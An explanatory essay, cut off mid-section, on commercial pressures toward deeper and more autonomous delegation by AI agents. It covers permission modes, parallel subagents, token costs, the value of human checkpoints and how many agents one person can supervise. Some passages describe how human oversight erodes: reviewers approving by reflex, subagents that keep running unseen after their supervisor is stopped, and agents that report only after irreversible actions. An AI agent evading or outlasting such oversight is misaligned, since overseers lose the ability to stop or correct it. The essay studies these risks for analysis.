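# Commercial pressures toward deeper and more autonomous delegation by AI agents

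## What is deeper and more autonomous delegation, and who decides how much of it there is?

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by using tools in a loop, such as running code or sending messages. The model plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contrasts this with the chatbots of a couple of years earlier, which only answered questions. People who hand work to an agent therefore hand over decisions as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a task into smaller pieces because delegation transfers authority and responsibility.

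Agents now often start other agents, run in the background and work for hours with few human approvals. Sellers and buyers of agents both stand to gain from this, but the models also became more reliable over the same period, so money may not explain the whole shift. People also use the word "autonomous" for at least two different changes.

### One job, four arrangements

Suppose a company's billing software misreads dates written in European order. The same faulty line appears in 400 files, and a programmer has to fix them all without breaking the invoices.

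With a chatbot, she pastes in a file, reads the suggested correction, copies it back and runs the tests. She does this 400 times, because the model only produces text and she must make every change to the company's files herself.

An agent that asks before each action does the typing, but a person still approves each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in this mode the agent reads files freely but stops before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. Each stop is a permission prompt, a request to approve one action. Permission prompts are the smallest kind of human checkpoint, a point where an agent must wait for a person to approve, correct or redirect it. A checkpoint can also cover more work, as when the agent presents a plan for the whole repair and the programmer approves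 it once. The harness enforces these stops. It is the software around the model that runs its loop, gives it tools and applies the permissions. A turn is the stretch of work between one human input and the next stop, and turns are short in Manual mode.

She can also switch on auto-approve, meaning any setting that lets actions go ahead without a person approving each one, and go home. Anthropic's auto mode replaces her approval with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions. A cruder setting bypasses nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Once she leaves, the work becomes an unattended run, which continues while no person is watching or answering. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, a background session keeps going after she closes the terminal, and in the morning she sees a row on a screen with a one-line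 summary written by a small model. Always-on agents, the subject of Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), go further because timers and incoming events can start a run without a message from a person.

Finally, an orchestrator can divide the job. This is an agent or program that splits a task, starts subagents to do the parts and combines their results. Claude Code has a packaged command for this kind of repair. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, the command splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in its own copy of the code and submits its own proposed change. Concurrency is the number of agents working for one user at the same time.

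A subagent normally starts without the programmer's conversation. It has its standing instructions and the orchestrating agent's summary of the task, and it sends back a summary of its own. If the programmer said that the tax module must stay as it is, the subagent receives that instruction only if the orchestrator repeats it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* also says that, by default, subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. Up to twenty can run at once, and there is no cap on the total over a session.

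### Depth and autonomy

Depth is the number of layers and parallel workers between the person and the action. Autonomy is how long and how freely the work continues without a checkpoint. The overnight agent is very autonomous but has almost no depth, since one agent does everything and leaves one record that the programmer can read in full. A system can also have depth without much autonomy. In Claude Code, background subagents pass every permission prompt up to the main session, and a message from another agent never counts as the user's approval. In Manual mode, the programmer may therefore have twenty agents between her and the files, all waiting for her approval.

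Researchers who write access rules for software separate the two for the same reason. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for authorising agents, distinguishes depth-bounded delegation, in which authority can pass down at most K links, from temporal delegation, in which authority expires at a set time. An agent with K set to zero and no expiry could run indefinitely but never delegate to another agent, while a large K with a ten-minute expiry would allow many agents to run, but only for ten minutes.

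In practice, though, more depth creates a reason for more autonomy. An agent in Manual mode that asks for permission every three minutes is a nuisance, but twenty of them produce a prompt every nine seconds. Nobody can read a command, think through what it might do to the invoices and answer sensibly at that rate all afternoon. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. People who add agents will therefore soon want fewer prompts. It is less clear how common this is outside programming. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found few that had deliberately connected agents to one another, with coding tools the main exception.

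*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a scale for autonomy alone. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and sorts agents by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
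| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and executes |
| 4 | Approver | Clears blockers, supplies credentials, signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

The four arrangements fit this scale imperfectly. Manual mode has low autonomy by this definition, because the agent must ask before every edit. A Level 4 agent also seeks approval, but only when it cannot proceed or is about to do something consequential. The overnight run falls short of Level 5 by design, since the programmer could interrupt it at any moment, yet while she sleeps she has less of a role than an observer does. The scale classifies designs, but a person's involvement also depends on how she uses them. Nor does the scale measure the depth of delegation.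 Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, so a subagent that regularly consulted its orchestrator could rate only Level 3 even if no human saw any of the exchange.

Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. To show this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and environment, would handle the same research request at each of the five levels. A developer can design a strong model to consult a person at regular intervals, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator as a tool has high autonomy but little agency.

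Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy, and few people would leave an agent alone overnight if it usually broke the tests. But a better model does not by itself remove a checkpoint, because somebody has to change a setting or decide to use one. Anthropic's usage records are at least consistent with this, since the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one.

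The amount of delegation also affects whether people can stop an AI system that is going wrong. Someone must notice the problem, find every running process and have time to act. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures based on Reddit reports and a user study, warns that consequential failures may go unnoticed as workflows grow longer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points to chains of delegating agents whose intermediate outputs no human reviews individually. Finding every process takes some knowledge of the product. In Claude Code, leaving a background session does not stop it, and the monitoring screen does not list that session's subagents on separate rows. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, one key interrupts the main agent, but the user must press a different shortcut twice to kill the session's background subagents. Reid and colleagues describe a worse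 case, in which someone terminates a supervising agent and its subagents keep running unseen. They propose a shutdown signal that passes from the orchestrator to everything it started. There may also be no time to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is receiving a notification and has no control.

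### Who decides, and who only bears the result

Model developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models and also sell agents that run on them. They usually charge by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. The programmer's subagents bring in revenue under this metered billing but only add to the vendor's costs under a flat-rate subscription, so a vendor does not always profit from a longer or wider run.

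Other companies build tools on models they do not own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. These tool makers charge customers for the product but also pay for tokens, often to a supplier that may be a competitor, so they have their own reasons to care how many subagents a task uses.

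Employers pay for the software and the programmer's hours, and they answer to customers if the invoices go out wrong. Workers who use the tools avoid tedious prompts but may have to answer for errors they never saw. Outsiders, such as a customer who receives a false demand for payment, have no say in the delegation and may not know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues report that most products in the index do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

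In Claude Code, the vendor, the employer and the programmer share control over the settings for delegation, and the outsiders have none. The vendor sets the default, which for terminal sessions is auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, and Manual mode on Enterprise plans and for customers who connect with an API key. An employer can impose a different starting mode, but programmers can still change mode with a keystroke, including to auto mode unless the employer has disabled it. Much the same models run under both defaults, so capability alone cannot explain the difference, and the type of customer evidently matters too. Depth is different because often no person decides on it case by case. Claude starts subagents when a task matches their descriptions, within limits that Anthropic sets and users can change.

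### What counts as commercial pressure

A commercial pressure here means a gain in money, time or market share from removing a checkpoint or adding a worker. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes such a gain when it says that with ordinary approvals "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". This shows that the vendor sees a benefit in removing the approval prompts, but not how large the benefit is or whether it outweighs the harm they prevent.

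Whether a checkpoint is worth keeping depends on who bears its cost and who bears the harm it prevents. Suppose each checkpoint takes up worker attention and agent time worth *c*, and has probability *p* of stopping an action that would do harm *H*. For everyone taken together, removing it is worthwhile when *c* > *pH*. A party that bears all of the cost but only a share *s* of the harm gains from removing it when *c* > *spH*, which is an easier condition to meet. As an invented example, suppose a checkpoint costs 20 cents and one in 10,000 prevents a $10,000 loss. Each checkpoint is then worth a dollar on average and should stay, but a company that would bear a tenth of the loss sees a benefit of only 10 cents and removes it. The pressure to remove checkpoints isn't necessarily bad, because where *p* is close to zero, a checkpoint wastes time and removing it harms nobody.

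Good evidence that the pressure is strong would be a large gain in real work after subtracting the cost of tokens, review and repairs, preferably measured by someone who does not sell agents. If vendors drop checkpoints when a rival does or when their billing changes, without a matching fall in error rates, money is a better explanation than capability. The hardest test of strong pressure is whether companies keep removing checkpoints after accidents and despite customers' objections and legal duties. Evidence that the pressure is weak would include employers leaving auto mode off when they could switch it on, or vendors giving up revenue to keep people in the loop.

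The rival explanations are serious. Anthropic attributes the return of always-on agents to models with better judgment and to falling prices. Its Opus 5.5 model cut the price of each solved task by 78% from Opus 5's level on one benchmark of long coding tasks, while the saving on ordinary work was about 40%. Better judgment is a change in capability, and although cheaper long runs are a commercial matter, they make extra workers attractive even if nobody pushed for fewer checkpoints.

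It is also possible that the prompts had stopped having any effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, or people may have stopped reading them. Anthropic had just removed the prompts from its default when it published the figure. The rejection rate alone does not favour either explanation, because it does not show how many harmful requests people approved.

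## What do parallel subagents gain, and what do they cost?

Parallel subagents can finish a job sooner than one agent because they work on its parts at the same time, and they may also produce a better result. Either gain takes extra tokens, including those used to divide the job and combine the results.

### Where the time goes

The orchestrator has to plan how to divide the task before any subagent can start. The subagents then work at the same time, each in its own context window (the text that a model can take into account at once), so none has access to what the others are finding. When they finish, the orchestrator resolves any contradictions between their results, or starts another round if something is missing.

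The user waits for the planning, the slowest subagent, and then the merging. The token bill is the sum of all the subagents' usage, even when they run in parallel.

Suppose an exporter needs the import rules for one product in ten countries, and each search takes six minutes. A single agent would take 60 minutes. Ten subagents working in parallel would take 14 minutes, with three for planning, six for searching and five for merging the results. Five subagents with two countries each would take 20 minutes, so doubling the team saves only six minutes. A slow search delays the team proportionally more than the single agent. If one country takes 20 minutes, the team of ten needs 28 minutes and the single agent needs 74, so the speed-up falls from 4.3 times to 2.6.

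Parallel computing has long had a formula for the limit. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up *S* from *n* workers when a share *p* of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in order:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*)

If half of a job must run in order, no number of workers can more than double its speed. If 95% of it can run in parallel, the limit is a 20-fold speed-up. In the export example, planning and merging are the serial part, and even a thousand subagents could not deliver the answer in under eight minutes. These limits come from Amdahl's law, which assumes that splitting a job adds no overhead. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term for how efficiently agents coordinate, which always makes the predicted speed-up lower than Amdahl's. The paper's argument for the term is that agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is vaguer than the protocols that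 connect processors.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had twenty small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many of them depended on one another. When 90% of the work could be done in parallel, the maximum speed-up for five agents under the law was about 3.6. The measured speed-up on these tasks, across team sizes, was typically 2.19 and significantly below the law's limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of it. Over all kinds of task, the median speed-up was 1.36 when tasks were assigned in advance and 0.88 when agents chose their own, which means that the typical team choosing its own tasks was slower than one agent. Agents in these teams edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work and exchanged many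 more messages.

*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces such losses to two kinds of extra work that a single agent avoids. Subagents rediscover what the orchestrator had already worked out, and someone must reconcile results that don't fit together. In the export example, all ten subagents might look up the same tariff code, and some might report duties per kilogram while others report them per item. Parallel work saves time only if the slowest branch, plus the rediscovery and reconciliation, takes less time than doing all the branches one after another.

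In their experiments, this condition often failed. On nine writing and programming tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, two earlier systems with parallel workers produced 13.4 and 15.9 words per second, against 17.2 for plain Claude Code. Lin and colleagues' own system applies the condition to each stage of a job, starts every subagent from a copy of the orchestrator's conversation and sets shared conventions beforehand. It finished 2.6 times faster than Claude Code on average, at similar quality. When the researchers let it run every eligible stage in parallel on four of the tasks, throughput fell by 32%. They chose the tasks and built the winning system, and words per second is a crude measure of useful work, but the 32% loss is still informative because it compares the system with itself. They also found that models are bad at judging how long a subtask will take (the correlation with the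 real time was 0.16), so an orchestrator that relies on its own time estimates may well split the wrong work.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trains its Kimi models to run large teams of subagents. According to its paper *Kimi K2.5*, the model can direct up to 100 subagents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The company measures speed in "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, added up over every stage of the task. On broad web searches, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as a team to reach a given score. A hundred subagents that each take ten steps in parallel count as only ten steps, so the measure leaves out the cost of running them all.

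During training, Moonshot's K2.5 orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, one step after another, a failure Moonshot calls serial collapse. Moonshot therefore rewarded it for starting subagents, and also for finished subtasks so that it would not start useless ones. Moonshot phased out both rewards as training went on. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes K2.5 as the most openly documented commercial case of trained orchestration among those it covers.

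The next version, K2.6, raised the limit to 300 subagents in April 2026, yet Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* still reports a speed-up of about 4.5 times. This would be expected if the slowest branch and the orchestrator limit the speed-up, although Moonshot may have repeated the old figure. Independent evidence also suggests that running more subagents doesn't necessarily save more time. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The models performed worst at the merging step.

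### The price of a saved hour

*Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, cites Anthropic figures from June 2025 showing that agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore used about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. At that ratio, if the single agent's ten searches cost $2, the team's cost about $7.50. The extra $5.50 saves 46 minutes, so the team is worth the cost when an hour saved is worth more than about $7.

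In general, a team breaks even when each hour saved is worth *C*(*m* − 1)/*h*, where *C* is the cost of the single agent, *m* is the team's cost as a multiple of *C*, and *h* is the number of hours saved. A professional's time is worth far more than $7 an hour, but the hours saved have that value only if somebody is waiting for the answer.

The multiples are also averages over whatever people used each product for. People probably took quick questions to the chat and broad research to the multi-agent system, so 3.75 is not the ratio for one task done both ways. Other ratios greatly change the break-even value of an hour. On tasks with strong serial dependencies, Mieczkowski and colleagues measured teams that used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. At those rates the $2 job would cost $11.66 and finish seven minutes sooner, so an hour would have to be worth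 about $84 for the team to break even. That value also rises with the single agent's bill. If its hour of searching had cost $40 instead of $2, the team would break even at about $143 an hour, even with Anthropic's multiples and the full 46 minutes saved.

### Better answers, or just more tokens?

Vendors also claim that parallel subagents give better answers. According to the same slides, Anthropic's multi-agent research system did 90.2% better, in relative terms, than a single agent on the company's internal evaluation of broad research questions. If both systems used tokens at the usual multiples, the multi-agent system also used almost four times as many, so the figure mixes the effect of delegation with the effect of using more tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) cites Anthropic for the view that extra compute explains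 much of the apparent advantage.

Anthropic later reported a far smaller gain on BrowseComp, a public set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The corrected system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives scores of 83.73% for the best single-agent set-up and 86.57% for the multi-agent one. The earlier result came from a different test, so the two results do not prove that the advantage shrank. The single agent already answered about five in six questions correctly, which left the multi-agent set-up little room to improve.

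Researchers can separate the effect of delegation from the effect of a larger budget by giving a single agent and a team the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT, is the largest such comparison. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, with one single-agent design and four team designs. The tools and prompts stayed the same, and each team's members shared the number of steps allowed to a single agent.

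| Benchmark | Kind of work | Teams compared with one agent, worst to best design |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% to +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

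The average across all cases was −0.3%, but almost none of them were close to it. Financial analysis gained because one subagent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the material and crafted the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used up its budget on messages about this work. The software results matter most for the commercial question because companies mainly use connected agents in coding tools. No team design beat the single agent on software tasks, although the smaller losses could be noise because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

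The budgets were not equal in tokens, however. Kim and colleagues estimate that the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent for the same performance, so the teams would probably have compared less well if the token budgets had been equal.

Tran and Kiela did hold the number of reasoning tokens constant, and they give a theoretical argument that a single agent should do better. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass along. The agents write *M* on the basis of *C*, so *M* can lose information about *Y* but cannot add any: *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). The argument assumes that the model uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so a team that filters the material first may do better.

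They tested this on questions that require several linked facts, with four models and five team designs. The single agent scored best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where no design reasoned usefully. With 500 tokens it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for agents that debated each other and 34.2% for workers that took separate subtasks in parallel. The questions were short and fit easily into one context window, which is when the theory most favours a single agent.

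A team of agents does not always outperform a single agent, even with more compute. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team had no advantage over a single agent with the same number of model calls. When the team had two to three times as much compute, both scored 0.739. Extra compute can also go to a single model, which answers the same question several times and returns its most common answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this method consistently beat automatically designed teams that cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts did better than the automatic ones on one dataset, so some of the losses come from poor design.

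*PACE* (2026) pools 516 multi-agent configurations from earlier studies. Letting the single model answer repeatedly instead of once lowers the teams' results relative to the single model's by about 3.6 points on average. The teams also do slightly worse than the single model when budgets match, but those figures come from Kim and colleagues and from Tran and Kiela, so they add no new evidence.

Using more tokens seems to help on difficult work. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated employees who each supervised a coding agent. Employees told to keep the agent working got 48.8% of software repairs right at 21,100 tokens per task, and those told to save tokens got 48.2% right at 9,400. But on the hardest repairs, the longer runs succeeded 39.8% of the time and the shorter ones 25.0%. The agents used no subagents, so delegation cannot explain the difference.

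Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from extra tokens, with financial analysis as the large exception. Teams may still be worth using, because comparisons at a fixed token budget don't count the benefit of finishing sooner, and few of these tests involve more material than one agent can read.

### Cheaper workers and repeated context

Equal-token tests also don't account for differences in token prices. An expensive model can plan and merge while cheaper models do the reading. claudefa.st, a third-party site, relays Anthropic's figures for BrowseComp, where each problem requires the agents to read about 31 million tokens. Claude Fable 5 with Claude Sonnet 5 as its workers scored 86.8% at $18.53 per problem, compared with 90.8% at $40.56 without the cheaper workers. For every 100 problems, the more expensive setup costs about $2,200 more and solves four more, which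 is roughly $550 per additional answer. Many customers would choose the cheaper team. On an easier subset, with about 0.37 million tokens of reading per problem, the same approach did worse than the single model.

Other evidence for using cheap subagents is weaker than it looks. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 with a pool of cheaper subagents averaged 50.5 points, while the best of the cheaper models working alone averaged 24.4. This shows that a strong orchestrator helps weaker models. It doesn't show whether the subagents help GPT-5.4, because the rules barred the orchestrator from doing any of the work itself and the researchers did not test GPT-5.4 alone.

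Whether subagents save or waste tokens also depends on how often the agents read the same text. An agent sends its whole context back to the model at every step, so reading accounts for most of the cost. Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a pilot with customer-service agents in which a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* argues for delegation because every file an agent opens stays in its context and makes later replies slower and more expensive, whereas a subagent can do a side search and keep the files it opens out of the main session.

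Caching weakens that argument. Providers store text that a model has recently read and charge less when the same session sends it again. Suppose a job needs 20,000 tokens of background and ten searches, each of which takes one step and adds 10,000 tokens. A single agent rereads everything at each step, for a total of 750,000 tokens. Ten subagents that each read the background and their own results need 300,000. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for rereading, the single agent costs as much as 183,000 full-price tokens, while ten subagents that cannot use its cache still cost as much as 300,000. These numbers are invented and leave out the orchestrator's work, but they show how a discount can reverse the comparison. If all ten subagents begin with identical text, the provider may be able to serve it from a shared cache, which would make the team cheaper again.

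MindStudio's *Why Claude Code Sub-Agents Cost 7x More Tokens*, a vendor's blog post, attributes the sevenfold increase to this duplication and takes the figure from Anthropic's documentation. There, the figure applies to "agent teams" whose members write plans before they act, not to subagents as the title suggests. The team members are full Claude sessions that message one another. Anthropic says ordinary subagents use fewer tokens than agent teams because they return only a summary to the main session.

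### Work that does not divide

Parallel work loses its advantage when one part needs the result of another. One task in Lin and colleagues' tests was to write a mathematics reference book with six chapters and four appendices that refer to one another. The chapters ran well in parallel, but throughput for the whole book rose from 34–41 words per second to 45–51 when one agent wrote the appendices in order.

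Customer conversations are also hard to divide among agents, because only one agent can talk to the customer. In a preregistered study, Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three on about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. Under a spending cap based on what the single agent used, the team's success rate was on average 28 points lower. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also did not make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the database, although preventing them was the main reason to have a policy adviser. Some of the 28-point gap may be due to this particular team's design, because the orchestrator never saw descriptions of the tools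 it was ordering another agent to use. The researchers built a fix but did not rerun the experiment with it. The result still counts against adding agents as a routine precaution.

A job that looks divisible can also turn out not to be. The UT Austin slides describe an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Over two weeks and about 2,000 sessions, they produced some 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. At one stage, however, all sixteen agents were trying to make Linux start and ran into the same bug. Each wrote its own fix and the fixes collided, so fifteen of the agents were only adding cost. Progress resumed after the harness was changed to compile most of the files with an established compiler and only a few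 with the new one. This gave each agent a different set of files to test, and therefore a different bug to find.

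## What does it cost to make an agent wait for a person?

An agent that stops for approval makes no progress until somebody answers. The wait is serial, like planning and merging, so extra subagents cannot shorten it. Each stop takes the reviewer's attention and delays the job, often for much longer than the review itself takes.

### Faster agents, same people

Suppose a job takes 60 steps of one minute each, and the agent asks for approval after every fifth step. The person has other work and takes eight minutes on average to reply. Twelve approvals add 96 minutes, so the job takes 156 minutes. If the agent asked for approval only once, at the end, the job would take 68 minutes.

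Waiting makes up 62% of the longer run. If a new model completes each step in six seconds, the agent's own work shrinks from an hour to six minutes, but the person takes just as long to respond. The run with twelve approvals then takes 102 minutes, 94% of it waiting, while the run with one approval takes 14 minutes. Removing eleven approvals made the job 2.3 times faster with the old model and makes it 7.3 times faster with the new one. Each gain in model speed therefore increases the incentive to remove approvals, even if vendors don't change their prices or products.

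An average reply time also hides the longest waits. Of the five harnesses tested in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), four wait indefinitely for an approval. If a request arrives just after the programmer leaves at six, the job stops until morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes when it stopped at 5 a.m. It quotes him crediting auto mode. A single approval request left unanswered at 10:05 would have stopped the work for the night.

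Delay only matters, though, if somebody needs the result soon. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail and found that only five had to respond in real time. The other 15 tolerated long processing times, and seven of those included human review. Interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than a colleague given the same task. An eight-minute wait matters little for work like this.

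An agent can also keep working while its question is open. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and each lack a piece of information. An agent can search for the answer, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with such work left may do better to ask early, because the person can reply while it works. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, coordinating the questions across agents lowered the average cost, which included delay, searches, interruptions and the person's time, by 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct, but the results show that some of the waiting comes from poor scheduling, which a vendor could fix without removing the person.

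### How many agents can one person supervise?

A person who isn't needed by one agent can check another. Researchers who wanted one operator to control several robots worked out a limit on this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate the fan-out:

*fan-out* = 1 + *NT* / *IE*

*NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. *IE*, the interaction effort, is roughly how long each check takes. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by counting how many checks fit into one neglect time. The operator can use each of those checks on another robot, and the "plus one" is the robot the operator has just left.

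If an agent can work alone for five minutes and each check takes one minute, a person can supervise 6 agents. If it can work alone for sixty minutes and a check still takes one minute, the person can supervise 61. But an hour's work usually takes longer to check than five minutes' work. If the check takes ten minutes, the person can supervise 7 agents, only one more than when each agent worked alone for five minutes.

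More generally, if checking takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the agent has worked, the fan-out is 1 + 1/*r*, no matter how often the person checks. Someone who needs one minute to check every five minutes of work can supervise six agents, whether she checks every five minutes or once a day. Checking less often saves her some interruptions, but to supervise 61 agents she has to review much less of their work, perhaps by reading summaries or relying on automated tests.

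Supervising several agents gets harder as they get faster. If an agent needs a check every five steps and each step takes six seconds instead of a minute, its neglect time drops from five minutes to thirty seconds. With one-minute checks, the fan-out falls from 6 to 1.5. To supervise six agents again, the person must let each one take fifty steps between checks.

Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that don't depend on one another. Operators also need time to work out what a robot has been doing since they last looked. Olsen and Goodrich say that each check takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator must remember every robot's state. They also warn that a longer neglect time may not help if the instructions take longer to write. That could easily happen with a detailed specification for an overnight run.

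In an experiment, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025, *Fan-Out Revisited*) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long the operator believes it can. A user who checks every five minutes gets little benefit from an agent that could safely run for an hour. A vendor can therefore sell more concurrency either by improving the agent or by persuading users to trust it more, but only improving the agent makes the work more reliable. Actual numbers are still far below 61. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*) report that each week just over 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once.

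### Why adjacent steps matter

Checkpoints also affect which work people give to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model that treats a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, let AI do it and review the result, or let AI pass its output straight to another AI step. Steps linked this way form a chain, and the person reviews only the final output.

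Let *t* be the time it takes to instruct the AI and review its final output once, and *q*ᵢ the probability that the AI gets step *i* right. The person repeats the attempt until every step succeeds, so a chain of *n* steps takes an expected

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

of her time. An extra step in the chain needs no extra review, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

Suppose a job has three steps and each review of the AI's work takes a person ten minutes (*t* = 10). The AI always gets the first and third steps right, and gets the middle one right 90% of the time. The person could do the middle step herself in five minutes, whereas delegating it would take about eleven minutes of her time, so on its own, that step should go to her. But if she does it, she must review the first and third steps separately, and the job takes her 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 minutes. If the AI does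 all three steps in one chain, she spends about 11 minutes. She saves time by giving up a step she is better at, but only because that removes a checkpoint.

The order of the work matters for the same reason. In an example from the paper, AI always gets half the steps right and nearly always gets the other half wrong. Each step takes five minutes by hand or one minute to manage. A ten-step job takes 30 minutes if the two kinds alternate and 26 if the steps AI gets right are done in a row. In an article about the research, MIT Sloan therefore recommends that companies group the tasks that suit AI and cut unnecessary handoffs.

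The best chain length also increases as models improve. If all the steps are alike and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, human time per step is lowest, according to the formula, for chains of nine or ten steps. At 99%, the best length is about a hundred steps, so this rise in reliability would be enough to justify removing nine out of ten checkpoints.

This depends on the model's generous assumptions that reviewing the end of a long chain takes no longer than reviewing a single step, that the reviewer recognises every failure, and that a failure only means trying again. If each step is 90% reliable, a ten-step chain fails about two times in three. That may be tolerable for a draft report, but not if step four emails customers.

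Demirer and colleagues tested the predictions by combining a database of occupational tasks with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. Steps done by AI tended to occur next to one another, and similar steps in different occupations were more likely to be done by AI where AI also did the neighbouring steps. Occupations whose AI-suited steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them. However, a GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and the data do not show that people built longer chains to avoid reviews.

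### Work that piles up after the agent

Removing checkpoints from a run may only move the checking elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that verification still takes work, because someone has to set limits beforehand, the system has to keep evidence during the run, and someone has to validate and repair the result afterwards. If that final check is slow, a faster agent mostly adds to the queue of results waiting for review.

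The best evidence on this comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The paper used Microsoft's internal data to help identify when developers adopted AI tools. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a current developer with no visible AI use might be using it privately. It then compared their output at successive stages, from lines of code to published releases.

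The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier output. "Supervised agents" work alongside the developer, while "autonomous agents" take a whole task and return a pull request (a proposed code change for others to review).

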